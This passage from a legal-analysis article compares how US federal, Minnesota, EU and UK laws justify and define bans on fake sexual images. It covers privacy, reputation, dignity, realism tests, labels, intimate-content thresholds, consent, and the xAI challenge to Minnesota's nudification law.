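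Vermont's law survived, but the prosecution failed. In *Vermont v. VanBuren* (2019), the court found no evidence that the complainant had a reasonable expectation of privacy in the photographs. She had sent them to a man, and the state had agreed that the two were not in a relationship at the time. The expectation of privacy that helped to justify the law therefore also limited whom the law protected.

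### Why a fake needs a different justification

A fake sexual image reveals no private fact, because viewers learn nothing true about how the person looks undressed. The Illinois Supreme Court quoted a scholar who argues that NCII is wrong because it exposes a person's body against her will, but the body in a fake is not hers. The court's comparison with medical records does not fit fakes either, because someone who invents a diagnosis for a neighbour has disclosed no record, although he may have defamed her.

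The expectation of privacy is just as hard to apply to fakes, because the maker may start from a public profile picture or from no photograph at all. A prosecutor who had to prove that the source was private, as in Vermont, would lose most cases about fakes.

Congress avoided this problem in the TAKE IT DOWN Act. For an authentic image of an adult, the Act requires that the publisher had reason to know of an expectation of privacy. For a digital forgery, according to the Congressional Research Service, it instead requires that the image was published without the person's consent. In both cases the government must prove harm or an intent to cause it, and the image must not be a matter of public concern. Replacing the privacy requirement with one about consent makes the offence fit fakes, but it removes one of the limits that led the court to uphold the Minnesota statute. A court that upholds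 the rule on forgeries will have to rely more heavily on the remaining limits.

The Minnesota Supreme Court's account of the state's interest applies better to fakes. The court relied on damage to victims' health and livelihoods, and an employer who finds a convincing nude picture may react the same way whether or not it is authentic. But the court was considering the effects of authentic images. A state defending a ban on fakes would need evidence that they cause comparable damage, and separate evidence for fakes that nobody believes.

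Five grounds might justify a ban in place of the missing private fact, and they cover different images. In the table, an undisclosed fake is one that viewers could mistake for real, a labelled fake is clearly marked as fake, and satire means something like the drawn caricature in case 5.

| Ground | Undisclosed fake | Labelled fake | Satire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual privacy | Yes, if privacy means control and not just secrecy | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, unless the law makes an exception |
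| Reputation and falsity | Yes | Usually not | No, if nobody takes it as fact |
| Control of one's likeness | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless the law makes an exception |
| Dignity | Yes | Yes | Often |
| Harassment | Only as part of conduct aimed at the person | Only as part of such conduct | Rarely |

### Reputation and falsity

Protecting reputation is the most familiar justification in US law, because defamation is already unprotected speech. A realistic nude picture of a woman can imply that she posed for it. If she did not, the publisher has communicated something false about her. This reasoning applies equally to an edited photograph and a picture generated from her name alone, because both create the same false impression.

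A ban on sexual fakes has to identify an injury to the person shown, because the public's interest in not being fooled is not enough to justify it. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against falsely claiming military honours. No opinion won a majority, but the plurality refused to treat false statements as a general category of unprotected speech. It distinguished lies that cause a legally recognised harm, as in defamation, fraud or invasion of privacy.

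A clear label removes most of the false impression, and with it most of this ground for a ban. A publisher could then avoid liability by writing "fake" under every picture, even though the picture may still humiliate the person depicted and people who copy it may crop the label out. Answering lies with the truth, the remedy *Alvarez* favoured, has the same weakness. A woman who tells everyone that a picture is fake can correct their beliefs, but they have still seen it.

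Damage to reputation also describes the injury poorly because it would make the wrong depend on people thinking less of a woman who they believe posed nude. She would still have reason to complain if a viewer saw nothing shameful in nudity and thought no less of her.

*Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988) concerned a mock liquor advertisement in a pornographic magazine. In it, Jerry Falwell, a nationally known preacher, seemed to recall a drunken sexual encounter with his mother. Small print labelled it a parody. The jury rejected Falwell's libel claim because no reasonable reader would have believed the story, but it awarded him damages for emotional distress. The Supreme Court overturned the award, holding that a public figure cannot recover for such distress without showing a false statement of fact, made by someone who knew it was false or recklessly disregarded the truth.

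That ruling gives the artist in case 5 a strong defence. Its effect on a labelled but photorealistic nude of an actress is less clear. She is a public figure, so on a literal reading she must show a false statement of fact. But the magazine had used mocking words and an ordinary portrait to attack a man who campaigned on public morals, and a court could decide that a nude picture of an actress makes no comparable point. The argument against protecting the image is stronger when it shows a private person, because the state rulings on NCII rely on the Supreme Court's view that purely private speech deserves less protection.

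### Sexual privacy and control of one's likeness

Privacy can mean control as well as secrecy. Danielle Citron, a US legal scholar, argued in *Sexual Privacy* (2019) that people need to manage access to their bodies and intimate lives, and that sexual deepfakes take over a person's sexual identity even though they do not show her actual body. On this view, the woman in case 1 has lost control over how strangers see her sexually. Labelling the image as fake does not restore that control, so this justification applies to both labelled and undisclosed fakes.

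This is probably the best account of what most drafters want to prevent. It explains why they single out sexual images and why it makes little difference whether software edited a photograph or composed a new picture. American precedent supports it only in part. The Illinois Supreme Court agreed with Vermont's that privacy law's long history made NCII a strong candidate for a new category of unprotected speech. But that history concerns the disclosure of private information, so a court would have to extend the reasoning to invented portrayals.

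This justification also applies to satire, since an explicit caricature takes the same control away from a politician. A law based on it therefore needs an exception for matters of public concern. The exception would protect the caricature, but publishers could also try to claim it by attaching a political slogan to an ordinary sexual fake.

A more general right to control one's likeness would avoid any argument about whether a fake is private. Many US states already recognise a right of publicity, which typically lets people object to commercial uses of their name or face. That right suits an actress whom an advertiser puts in a sexual picture without paying her, but it works less well for a schoolteacher faked in a similar picture, because her objection has nothing to do with lost fees.

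A right to control one's likeness would be far too broad if it extended beyond commercial use, because people could veto unflattering cartoons, biographical films and news photographs. A legislature would have to limit the right to sexual images and then justify treating them differently, which requires an appeal to privacy or dignity. Likeness is more useful for identifying who may complain than for explaining why the image is wrongful.

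### Dignity

*The First Amendment and Child Exploitation* (2025), a note in the Alabama Law Review, distinguishes three views of the harm in morphed images of children. The narrowest view counts only physical abuse as harm. A broader view also counts fakes that viewers cannot tell from authentic images, because they damage reputations and complicate prosecutions. The note argues for a third view, that any sexual use of an identifiable child's image violates the child's dignity, even if the picture is crude or the child never learns of it.

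The note limits its argument to minors, but the same reasoning could apply to adults. Keren-Paz's proposal to extend English civil liability to images known to be fake similarly relies on the idea that an image can demean a woman without deceiving anyone. Protecting dignity justifies banning labelled fakes more directly than protecting reputation does. It also fits the finding in *Anderson* that the harm does not depend on how real the image looks.

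Dignity is a difficult justification because satire often sets out to demean. In *Falwell* the Court refused to let juries punish speech for being outrageous, because that standard would make it too easy for them to punish views they disliked. A "degrading" standard has the same defect. A prohibition could reduce the problem by defining the sexual content precisely, so that jurors make no general judgment about dignity. Dignity would then be the legislature's reason for acting, but no one would have to prove that it was violated. Even so, a US court would look for an actual problem that the law solves, and an affront to a woman who never learns of the picture is hard to document. The majority and the dissent in *Zidel* disagreed on much the same point.

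### Harassment

Harassment law concerns what someone does to another person, and a fake image can be part of that. In *S.D. v. N.B.* (2023), a man had posted fantasies about a woman being raped or shot, put her picture on a dating app, and used software to make images of her naked and under attack. New Hampshire's highest court held that such images can constitute harassment, according to the Concord Monitor's *Deepfake computer images can constitute harassment says NH Supreme Court* (2023). The same court had protected Zidel's private possession fifteen years earlier. The two rulings are compatible because the man in the later case had directed his conduct at the woman, and the images were only one part of that conduct.

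If fake sexual images are banned as harassment, it hardly matters whether they are labelled. A man who sends a woman fifty fake nudes of herself harasses her even if every image is marked as fake. Satire usually isn't harassment, because a caricaturist addresses the public and does not pursue the politician personally. The harassment ground therefore raises fewer free-speech problems than the others.

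Requiring intent to harass also leaves out many of the cases that prompted the new laws. The Minnesota Supreme Court, quoting the Illinois Supreme Court, noted that people share intimate images for profit, notoriety or entertainment, or for no particular reason. Someone who makes fakes of a colleague to amuse an online forum may hope that she never finds out. Such a requirement would exclude him, although she could still lose a job because of the pictures. The Illinois majority was concerned about a similar gap when it rejected an intent requirement for authentic images.

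A legislature can rely on more than one ground. A ban on publishing undisclosed fakes of private people has the firmest support, because both sexual privacy and reputation justify it. The case for banning labelled fakes depends on dignity or on privacy as control, and state courts ruling on authentic images endorsed neither as a reason to punish a picture that reveals nothing true.

### The European balance

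The European Convention on Human Rights protects private life in Article 8 and freedom of expression in Article 10, and the European Court of Human Rights gives neither automatic priority. A state does not have to show that a fake belongs to an unprotected category of expression to justify banning it. Article 8 can also oblige a state to protect people from one another.

In *Von Hannover v. Germany (No. 2)* (2012), Princess Caroline of Monaco complained that German courts had allowed a magazine to publish a photograph of her on a skiing holiday. The court called a person's image one of the chief attributes of her personality and said that protecting it presupposes control over its use. It then weighed several factors:

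- whether the publication contributed to a debate of general interest
- how well known the person was, and what the report was about
- how she had behaved towards the press before
- the content, form and consequences of the publication
- the circumstances in which someone took the photograph

The princess lost, mainly because the picture accompanied a report on how her family was coping with the illness of her father, the reigning prince. None of the listed factors requires a publication to reveal a true private fact, so a court could apply them to a fake nude. Labeling the image as fake would affect the form and consequences of the publication but would not settle the case.

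The court had already considered a sexual image of real people that nobody could have mistaken for authentic. In *Vereinigung Bildender Künstler v. Austria* (2007), a Vienna gallery had exhibited a large painting of public figures in sexual positions. Otto Mühl had painted the naked bodies and added heads from newspaper photographs. Walter Meischberger, an Austrian politician shown in the painting, obtained an order against further exhibition. The gallery's association complained that the order violated Article 10.

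It won by four votes to three. The majority treated the painting as caricature and thought it concerned Meischberger's public standing as a politician more than his private life. They also noted that he was one of the less well-known people in the picture, and that the order had no limit in time or place. The dissenting judges thought artistic freedom did not extend this far at the expense of another person's dignity.

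A US court applying *Falwell* would probably reach the same result more directly, since the painting contained no factual claim about a public figure. The two systems would differ more over a photorealistic nude of a private woman, labelled as fake and with no commentary. The Convention recognises her right to control her image, and the publisher's claim to free expression would be weak, whereas a US court would start by presuming that a content-based ban is invalid. The European approach makes it easier to defend a prohibition that covers known fakes, but artists may not know whether a sexual caricature is lawful until a court has weighed the competing rights.

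## Defining the banned image by its source, its likeness or its realism

The drafter of a ban has to describe the banned image in words that a court can apply. Legislators have combined the tests of source, likeness and realism in different ways, so laws passed for much the same reason can cover different images.

### Six definitions

- The U.S. Code's *Definitions for chapter*, section 2256 of title 18, contains the rule on morphed images, which covers pictures "created, adapted, or modified" to look like sexual images of an identifiable minor. An identifiable minor is a recognisable actual person who either was under eighteen when someone made the picture, or "whose image as a minor was used" to make it.
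- Minnesota's 2023 law on sharing sexual deepfakes, in the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Nonconsensual Dissemination of a Deep Fake Depicting Intimate Parts or Sexual Acts*, covers recordings and electronic images "so realistic that a reasonable person would believe" they depict an individual's speech or conduct. Making them must have depended substantially on technical means rather than on a human impersonator.
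- Minnesota's 2026 law on nudification services, the Minnesota Legislature's *Prohibition on Nudification Technology*, covers altering or generating a picture of an identifiable individual so that it shows intimate parts that were "not depicted in an original unaltered image or video" of that person. The result must also be realistic enough to convince a reasonable person that the intimate parts are hers. A federal appeals court temporarily blocked this law in October, as MPR News reported in *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026).
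- The TAKE IT DOWN Act uses the term "digital forgery". U.S. Congress defined this as an intimate picture of an identifiable individual that someone created by technological means and that a reasonable person, viewing it as a whole, would find "indistinguishable from an authentic visual depiction of the individual".
- The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) added Article 5(1)(ba) to the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. It concerns AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's consent.
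- The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* introduced the "purported intimate image" into the law of England and Wales. Such an image "appears to be, or to include, a photograph or film of the person" in an intimate state, but is not, or is not only, a photograph or film of that person. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* reuses the definition in its offence on image generators.

### When an original photograph matters

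Under all six definitions, an edited photograph is banned only if the result shows a recognisable person or looks real. The definitions differ on whether an image must be an edited photograph to be banned.

Under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a forgery can be a new picture or an altered one, because the Act mentions altering an authentic picture only as an example, after the words "including by". The EU text also covers both, by pairing "generates" with "manipulates". The UK definition depends on what a picture appears to be, and it mentions editing only to exclude minor changes. Minnesota's 2023 law refers to representations "substantially derivative" of a recording or photograph, but adds them to a list that already includes any electronic image.

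In the federal law on minors, a source photograph can determine whether the person depicted counts as a minor. If she was a minor when the image was made, the prosecutor does not have to show that any photograph was used. If she was already an adult, an image of her as a minor must have been used. The law therefore covers a woman of thirty whose school photograph someone alters today. A related offence in the U.S. Code is narrower, because it punishes distributing an "adapted or modified depiction" of an identifiable minor, or producing one in order to distribute it, but omits the word "created". Someone who generated a likeness from a written description could argue that he had adapted nothing, although prosecutors can avoid that argument by charging an offence that uses the whole definition.

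Only Minnesota's 2026 law makes an original image part of the definition, which helps whoever brings the case. The original proves the person exists. If a lawyer can lay it beside the fake, a jury can see exactly what the software added, and a defendant can hardly claim the resemblance is a coincidence. A law confined to edited photographs also does not cover wholly invented people, so it avoids most of the protected speech that led to the federal ban on virtual images being struck down in 2002.

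However, the original may be hard to find. A user can delete it, and a service may not keep the upload or the result. The woman can supply the photograph if it came from her own social media page, but she may never have seen it if a stranger took it in the street.

The United Kingdom and the European Union also compare the result with the original, but only to exempt harmless edits. Under the UK Act, modifying a photograph of a person does not create a purported intimate image if the edit adds neither intimate content nor another person. The EU exclusion covers edits that neither increase the exposure of intimate parts nor alter the nature of sexual activity. The recitals, which are explanatory paragraphs before the operative text, give the examples of changing the background, adding a text heading and raising the contrast. A lost original is less of a problem under these rules because the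 person who made the edit has the most reason to produce it.

The comparisons also measure different things. Suppose someone alters a video of a couple having sex so that it shows a different and more degrading act. The EU ban covers this because the nature of the activity has changed. Minnesota's 2026 definition probably does not cover it if every intimate part in the result was already visible in the original.

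### Images with no single original

Minnesota's 2026 law applies to pictures that a service has "generated" as well as altered, so the legislature probably meant to cover case 3, the realistic nude generated from a woman's name. But the definition still refers to an original unaltered image, and that nude isn't made from any particular photograph.

On a narrow reading, the original must be the picture that the process started from, so the law misses case 3. On a broad reading, the original can be any authentic picture of the woman, so her passport photograph is enough to show that the software added something. The phrase "an original", rather than "the original", favours the broad reading, but the state's account of the law fits the narrow one better. The Minnesota Attorney General's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) describes the law's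 purpose as preventing the depiction of intimate parts that people did not choose to present "to the world in a particular image", and its main examples start with a photograph of someone who was dressed.

The broad reading also has a drawback. The wording that covers a picture generated from a name could also cover case 4, in which an invented nude figure turns out to resemble a real woman. She will have clothed photographs like anyone else, viewers may believe the body is hers, and the definition does not require that anyone had her in mind.

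No visible feature distinguishes the two pictures, so a drafter has to rely on what the maker knew or wanted. The UK offence does this by requiring that someone "intentionally creates" a purported intimate image of another person. The EU ban on using an AI system applies only if the user's purpose was to produce the prohibited material. Minnesota's 2026 definition has no such requirement, which is one reason to prefer the narrow reading despite the gap it leaves.

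Models adapted to one person pose a further difficulty, because that person's photographs contribute to every output but no output corresponds to a particular photograph. A definition limited to "altered" photographs would miss these images. The federal phrase about an image "used in creating" the picture fits much better, because it requires only that a photograph contributed to the picture.

Even that wording leaves a problem of proof when one person adapts the model using photographs of the woman and shares it online, and another downloads it and makes the sexual pictures. The downloader may never have possessed a photograph of her, and the person who adapted the model may have made nothing sexual. A likeness-based definition avoids this problem because it depends only on whether she is recognisable in the result.

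### The argument that every output derives from photographs

Because image generators learn partly from photographs of real people, one could argue that everything they produce derives from those photographs. If a court accepted this, a ban based on derivation would also cover wholly invented images and would lose the limit that made it easier to defend.

The argument is true in a weak sense. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers slightly in response to each picture, so every picture has some influence on what the model can produce. But this influence links an invented face to millions of people at once and doesn't injure any particular one of them.

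A stricter test would be whether an image would change substantially if the developer removed every photograph of one person from the collection and trained the model again. A nude of an invented figure would almost always look much the same, whoever the removed person was. A nude of a famous actress, requested by name, would no longer have her face if the removed photographs were hers.

Under this test, a derivation-based definition would cover many images generated from a person's name, but the test would work poorly in court. Retraining a large model to settle a lawsuit would be far too expensive, and developers often keep their training data secret. The parties would also have to pay experts to establish what a jury could usually decide by looking at the picture.

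Even if "used" were broad enough to include training, the federal law on minors also requires the person to be "recognizable as an actual person" in the result. Someone whose photograph was one of millions in the training data is not recognisable in an invented face. But if a generator accidentally reproduces a face from its training data, that person is recognisable and her photograph did contribute, although nobody chose her. The user's liability should then depend on what he knew.

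The UK Parliament had to exclude invented people expressly because the *Sexual Offences Act 2003* contains a general rule that an image of a person includes an image of an imaginary person. Without an exclusion, that rule could have made it an offence to create a realistic nude of an invented person, since an imaginary person cannot consent. Parliament disapplied the rule for purported intimate images in 2025 and for the offence on image generators in 2026. A separate UK provision on images of children, under the heading *Criminal offences*, expressly includes an imaginary child.

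### Who must be able to recognise the person

"Identifiable" sounds like a single idea, but the definitions differ over who has to do the identifying and what they may use.

Both Minnesota laws accept identification by the depicted person or by anyone else. This helps when only the woman or a former partner would recognize her, such as from a scar. It also means the complainant can be the only witness who identifies her, which matters most when the resemblance is weak or accidental.

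The federal law on minors requires that the person be recognisable as an actual person, but does not require proof of who she is. A realistic face no longer proves that a real child was involved, so prosecutors who cannot name the child may need to find the source photograph, even though the definition does not require one.

The TAKE IT DOWN Act requires that the individual appear in the picture "in whole or in part" and that her face, likeness or other distinguishing characteristic be "displayed in connection with" it. Strictly speaking, nobody has to recognise her, so any visible face seems to be enough, even if few viewers know whose it is. The words "in connection with" may also cover a headless body posted next to the woman's profile picture.

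The laws differ more on captions. Under Minnesota's 2023 law, personal information displayed with the image can be enough to identify the person, and the law lists names, nicknames, addresses, telephone numbers, social media accounts and location data. A name fits the federal Act less easily, because the Act's examples of a distinguishing characteristic, a unique birthmark and "other recognizable feature", suggest something physical.

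If someone asks a generator for a nude picture of a woman who is not famous, and its training data contained no pictures labelled with her name, it will return an invented face. The user can still publish the picture under her name, and an employer who has never met her may believe it shows her. In Minnesota the caption makes her identifiable, but under the federal Act a defendant could argue that neither her face nor any other part of her appears in the picture. A drafter who wants to cover such false attributions should say so expressly, because a test based only on likeness will not cover them.

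The EU amendment does not define "identifiable natural person". The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, uses the same phrase and treats a name as a possible identifier, so a court may well adopt that law's meaning. The UK definition has no separate identifiability test but requires the picture to appear to be a photograph of the person. The Act does not specify whether a caption can create that appearance.

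A body can also identify a person. In case 2, another woman's face was put on a performer's body. Even if viewers recognise the performer by a tattoo, she has little protection. Minnesota's 2023 law protects individuals who appear to do something they did not do, and she did what the picture shows. The state's 2026 definition does not cover her because her intimate parts were visible in the original, and the EU ban does not because the edit exposed no more of her. The tattoo might make her identifiable under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, but the Act excludes what a person voluntarily exposed in a commercial setting.

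The performer's best argument is under UK law, where the exclusion for harmless edits does not apply if the result shows someone who was not in the original photograph. A face swap adds such a person, so if the altered picture still appears to be a photograph of the performer, she may have a claim that she would not have under the other definitions.

### How real the picture must look

The five definitions that cover adults all include a realism test, so none of them covers the drawn caricature in case 5. Nor do they cover a crude collage of a schoolteacher's face on a naked body, even if her pupils share it widely. The only realism requirement in the federal provision on identifiable minors is that the minor "appear" to engage in sexually explicit conduct. A neighbouring provision of U.S. Code section 2256 covers images "indistinguishable" from those of an actual minor and exempts drawings,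 cartoons, sculptures and paintings. That exemption is tied to the word "indistinguishable", which the provision on identifiable minors does not use.

"Indistinguishable" seems stricter than "so realistic that a reasonable person would believe". A picture with a malformed hand may convince most people who glance at it, but a careful viewer can tell that it is fake, so a defendant under the TAKE IT DOWN Act could argue that it is distinguishable from an authentic one. Congress prevented this argument in the law on minors by defining the word as "virtually indistinguishable" and making the test what an ordinary viewer would conclude. The TAKE IT DOWN Act does not repeat that definition, but a court could borrow it, and the Act's own reference to a reasonable person viewing the picture "as a whole" supports that reading.

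The difference may reverse as the public grows more sceptical. People who know how easily software produces fake nudes may stop believing any nude picture of a celebrity, even an authentic one. A defendant could then argue that no reasonable person would believe his picture was authentic, and a test based on belief would fail just as the fakes became perfect. A test based on "indistinguishable" would still cover the picture, because viewers who have no idea whether it is authentic still cannot distinguish it from an authentic one.

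Laws also differ on what has to look real. The TAKE IT DOWN Act applies its test to the whole picture, so it probably does not cover a photorealistic nude of a senator riding a dragon, which is easy to tell from an authentic photograph. Under the EU recitals, by contrast, realism depends on whether the face, voice or body looks credible, "regardless of the realism of the context" and even if the body does not match the person's actual appearance. The dragon would not affect whether the image counts as realistic, but a cartoonish or physically impossible body would.

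Minnesota's 2026 law applies only if the viewer believes that the body part belongs to the identifiable individual, and the rest of the scene seems irrelevant. This weakens the Minnesota Attorney General's argument in the xAI case that the realism test "necessarily excludes parody and satire" because nobody could reasonably take parody as a statement of fact. The Attorney General's brief supports this argument by citing the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Denying Plaintiffs' Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* in *Kohls v. Ellison*, which concerned a different Minnesota deepfake law.

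The state's reading works for a drawing but not for every photorealistic joke. One of xAI's examples is a male politician turned into a shirtless strongman. Viewers may understand that he never posed like that and still assume that the chest is his. The state also argues in its brief that a satirist can make this picture with an application such as Photoshop, which is exempt because it requires skill. If the definition excluded all satire, the satirist would not need the exemption. The state's reading still has some legal weight, because a court hearing a facial challenge must consider a narrowing interpretation that the enforcing agency offers.

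### Labels and visible watermarks

Someone could stamp "AI-generated" across a photorealistic nude or write it in the caption. None of the adult definitions mentions labels, so whether a label takes the image outside a definition depends on the wording of its realism test.

Labeling a picture as fake would help a defendant most under Minnesota's 2023 law, because a reasonable person who read the label would not believe that the picture depicts the woman's conduct. For nude pictures, the law also requires that the false intimate parts be "presented as" hers, and a publisher who says they are fake has arguably presented them as not hers.

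There are reasonable arguments both ways on whether the TAKE IT DOWN Act covers a fake that is labelled as one. A defendant could argue that a reasonable person views the picture as a whole, including a stamp across the middle. A caption is a weaker defence, because it lies outside the picture. The government could reply that a label does not distinguish a fake from an authentic photograph, since anybody can put the same label on either. The CPS, the public prosecution service for England and Wales, notes in its guidance on images of children that technology exists to make photographs appear AI-generated. The government's reading serves the Act's purpose better, but US courts sometimes resolve doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour.

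The problem would be worse under Minnesota's 2026 law, which regulates services. If a visible watermark made a picture fail the realism test, a nudification service could keep operating by watermarking every picture. A court would have good reason to reject that result. The customer who ordered the picture always knows it is fake, so the reasonable person in the definition must be someone who does not know that. It makes sense to assume that this person also sees the picture without the watermark, though the text does not say so.

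The EU and UK definitions are less vulnerable to labels. The test in the EU recitals is whether the body looks credible, and a label does not change that. In the UK, an image qualifies if it "includes" what appears to be a photograph of the person, and the picture under a stamped label still looks like one. A defendant could object that it does not appear to be a photograph *of that person* once viewers have read that it is not.

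A drafter can close the loophole for labelled images by requiring courts to disregard any label or watermark when judging the picture. In the United States, this would also mean defending the ban on grounds of privacy or dignity instead of reputation.

### The six cases compared

The table assumes that someone has made the picture, published it or supplied the tool, whichever each law prohibits. It leaves out the federal law on minors because all six cases involve adults. "Probably" marks a result that depends on interpretation, and "uncertain" means the text supports either answer.

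| Case | Minnesota 2023 | Minnesota 2026 | TAKE IT DOWN Act | EU AI Act | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Clothed photograph edited to look nude | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| 1a. The same picture with a visible "AI-generated" stamp | Probably not | Uncertain | Uncertain | Probably covered | Probably covered |
| 2a. Face on a performer's body: the woman whose face it is | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
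| 2b. The same picture: the performer | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not | Uncertain |
| 3. Realistic nude generated from a name | Covered | Uncertain | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| 4. Invented figure who resembles a real woman | Probably not | Uncertain | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not |
| 5. Drawn nude caricature of a politician | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
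| 6. Woman changes her own dress to a bikini | Not covered | Probably covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

The "probably not" results for case 4 depend on the publisher's mental state, so they could change after the woman complains. A publisher who learns that viewers mistake the figure for her, and leaves it online under a caption that encourages the mistake, can no longer claim ignorance. Minnesota's 2023 law would be the easiest to apply to him, because it covers people who reasonably should know that the depicted person did not consent. Under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a prosecutor would have to show that he knowingly published a forgery "of" her, and it is unclear whether an image that depicted no real person when it was made can become a forgery of her because he kept it online.

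In case 6, Minnesota's 2026 law differs from the others because its definition does not mention consent. In its brief, the state treats an image as nudification if it shows a person in swimwear who was fully clothed in the original. It responds to the point about consent by noting that a willing adult can simply take the photograph she wants. Under the EU recitals, the ban does not cover clothing try-on tools if they expose no intimate parts or the person has explicitly agreed.

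## Intimate content, consent and exceptions

A ban covers a realistic picture of a recognisable woman only if it shows enough of her body. Legislators have set different thresholds, and many of the images that drew attention in early 2026 meet some of them but not others. The University of Oxford (2026) described how people could upload a photograph to Grok and receive an image of the same person in underwear, a bikini or transparent clothing.

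### What counts as intimate

The TAKE IT DOWN Act takes its list of covered content from a 2022 federal law that lets people sue over the disclosure of intimate images. That law, which appears in the US Code as *Civil action relating to disclosure of intimate images*, covers the "uncovered genitals, pubic area, anus, or post-pubescent female nipple" of an identifiable person, along with sexually explicit conduct and the display of sexual fluids. It omits buttocks and every part of the breast except the nipple. Transparent clothing is a difficult case, because a nipple under sheer fabric is visible but arguably not "uncovered".

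Minnesota's 2026 law on nudification services takes its definition of intimate parts from the state's criminal code. The Minnesota Legislature's *2025 Minnesota Statutes* (2025) includes the primary genital area, groin, inner thigh, buttocks and "breast of a human being". The code uses this list to define illegal touching, where including the inner thigh clearly makes sense. The list suits images less well, because ordinary clothing such as running shorts also exposes the inner thigh.

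An early Minnesota Legislature draft of the bill took its definition from a different statute and covered only pictures altered to "reveal" an intimate part. A later draft switched to the criminal-code list and changed "reveal" to "depict". The definition only works if the part has to be bare or nearly so. Read literally, "depict" could include a body part under clothes, but then the clothed original would already depict it, and undressing the person would add nothing new.

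The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which contains the Digital Omnibus, lists intimate body parts only in its recitals. They name the genitals, pubic area, anus, exposed buttocks and exposed female breasts, nipples or areolae, and exclude partly nude pictures that reveal none of these. The ban therefore does not cover pictures of people in ordinary underwear or swimwear, although it might cover pictures of someone in a thong. The recitals do not mention transparent clothing, but it probably "reveals" whatever viewers can see through it.

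The law of England and Wales treats underwear and swimwear differently even when they cover the same skin. Under the *Sexual Offences Act 2003*, "exposed" genitals, buttocks or breasts include those visible through wet or transparent clothing and those covered only by underwear. Digitally blurred body parts also count as exposed if the blurred area is no bigger than underwear would be. But the Act excludes anything "of a kind ordinarily seen in public", except breastfeeding, and so excludes most swimwear. The New Statesman (2026) concluded that Grok's underwear images could be unlawful and its bikini images lawful, unless the prompts had built up a clearly sexual scene. Clare McGlynn, a law professor who has helped draft legislation on deepfakes, similarly warned in the Big Issue that the new offences might not cover some of the images.

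The UK rule follows social convention, which makes it easy to explain to a jury, but it lets someone make a fake image of a colleague in a bikini without committing an intimate-image offence. The objection that she never chose to appear that way is as strong for a bikini as for underwear. A drafter who accepts this objection needs a lower threshold for what counts as intimate, and will then have to decide how to treat holiday pictures, fitness advertising and clothing apps.

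The table shows whether an edited picture meets each law's content threshold. It assumes that the person was fully clothed in the original and that the edited picture shows no sexual activity or pose.

| What the edit shows | TAKE IT DOWN Act | Minnesota 2026 | EU AI Act | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman with bare buttocks | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Woman's breasts through transparent clothing | Uncertain | Probably | Probably | Yes |
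| Woman in ordinary underwear | No | Probably | No | Yes |
| Woman in an ordinary bikini (case 6) | No | Probably | No | No |
| Man without a shirt | No | Uncertain | No | No |

Three of the four laws would allow the edit in case 6 even if a stranger had asked for it, because the content is too mild. Minnesota's law probably prohibits it even when the woman in the picture asks, because a bikini leaves the inner thighs bare and the law's definition has no consent element. xAI has attacked that omission in court.

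Whether a prohibition covers an image of a shirtless man depends on the meaning of "breast". Federal law and the EU recitals specify female anatomy. The UK Act does not, but in 2008 the Court of Appeal held that "breasts" in the Act's voyeurism offence did not include the exposed male chest, according to LCCSA's *EWCA Crim 1174* (2008), a solicitors' association's note on the case. A Minnesota court could read its state's list the same way, although the phrase "of a human being" in that list suggests that it includes men. xAI's example of a politician turned into a shirtless strongman depends on that broader reading.

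### Consent to what, and in what form

Someone can agree to pose for a photograph without agreeing to let anyone alter it. Consent to publication is separate from both, and it is the only consent that matters under the TAKE IT DOWN Act. A person does not give that consent merely by agreeing to an image's creation or showing it to somebody. The US Department of Justice's *Sharing of Intimate Images Without Consent* gives victims the same advice about the 2022 civil law. A uniform act that some states have adopted is worded more cautiously. In the version that WomensLaw reproduces, earlier consent does not establish consent "by itself", so a defendant can still offer it as part of the evidence.

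The US federal definition of consent is "an affirmative, conscious, and voluntary authorization", free from force, fraud, duress, misrepresentation or coercion. The EU ban requires "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent" to the particular generation or manipulation. Both rule out silence and pressure. If a woman tells a friend that he may do whatever he likes with her pictures, she has probably given authorization under the US definition, but her consent does not meet the EU requirement, because it is not specific and she can hardly be informed about pictures that nobody has thought of yet. Even a careful user may struggle to meet it, because a generator can return something different each time it runs.

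UK law is the most permissive on this point. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, general consent to creating a fake is enough if it covers the particular act. A defendant who reasonably believed that the person depicted consented is also not liable, and the court must consider any steps he took to find out. But the Act makes requesting a fake a separate offence, with its own consent requirement. A friend who has a woman's consent to ask one app for a picture still commits the offence if he posts the request on a public forum without her agreement, or asks for a detail that she did not agree to. He commits it whether or not anyone makes the image.

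None of these laws has a general rule on withdrawing consent. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation lets people withdraw consent to the use of their data at any time, without making earlier use unlawful, and the same approach would work for images. A picture made with consent would still have been made lawfully, but the maker could not produce another after the person depicted withdrew consent.

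Publication is harder, because an image stays online. The TAKE IT DOWN Act's removal process applies to images published "without the consent" of the person shown. That wording does not cover a woman who agreed to the posting and now regrets it, although she has a good argument against anyone who reposts the picture after she objects. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 addresses one form of limited consent by creating an offence of making a lasting copy of an intimate picture that someone shared for temporary viewing. The offence also covers realistic computer-made pictures, and it takes effect only once ministers appoint a date.

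### Earlier sexual images and public careers

An actress who has performed nude, or a woman who sells sexual pictures of herself, has consented only to particular pictures, though a defendant may argue that her consent covers fakes too. She chose what to do, with whom, for which audience and at what price, and the maker of a fake takes those choices away. Fame is even weaker evidence of consent, since a politician who seeks publicity for her views has not agreed to any sexual portrayal.

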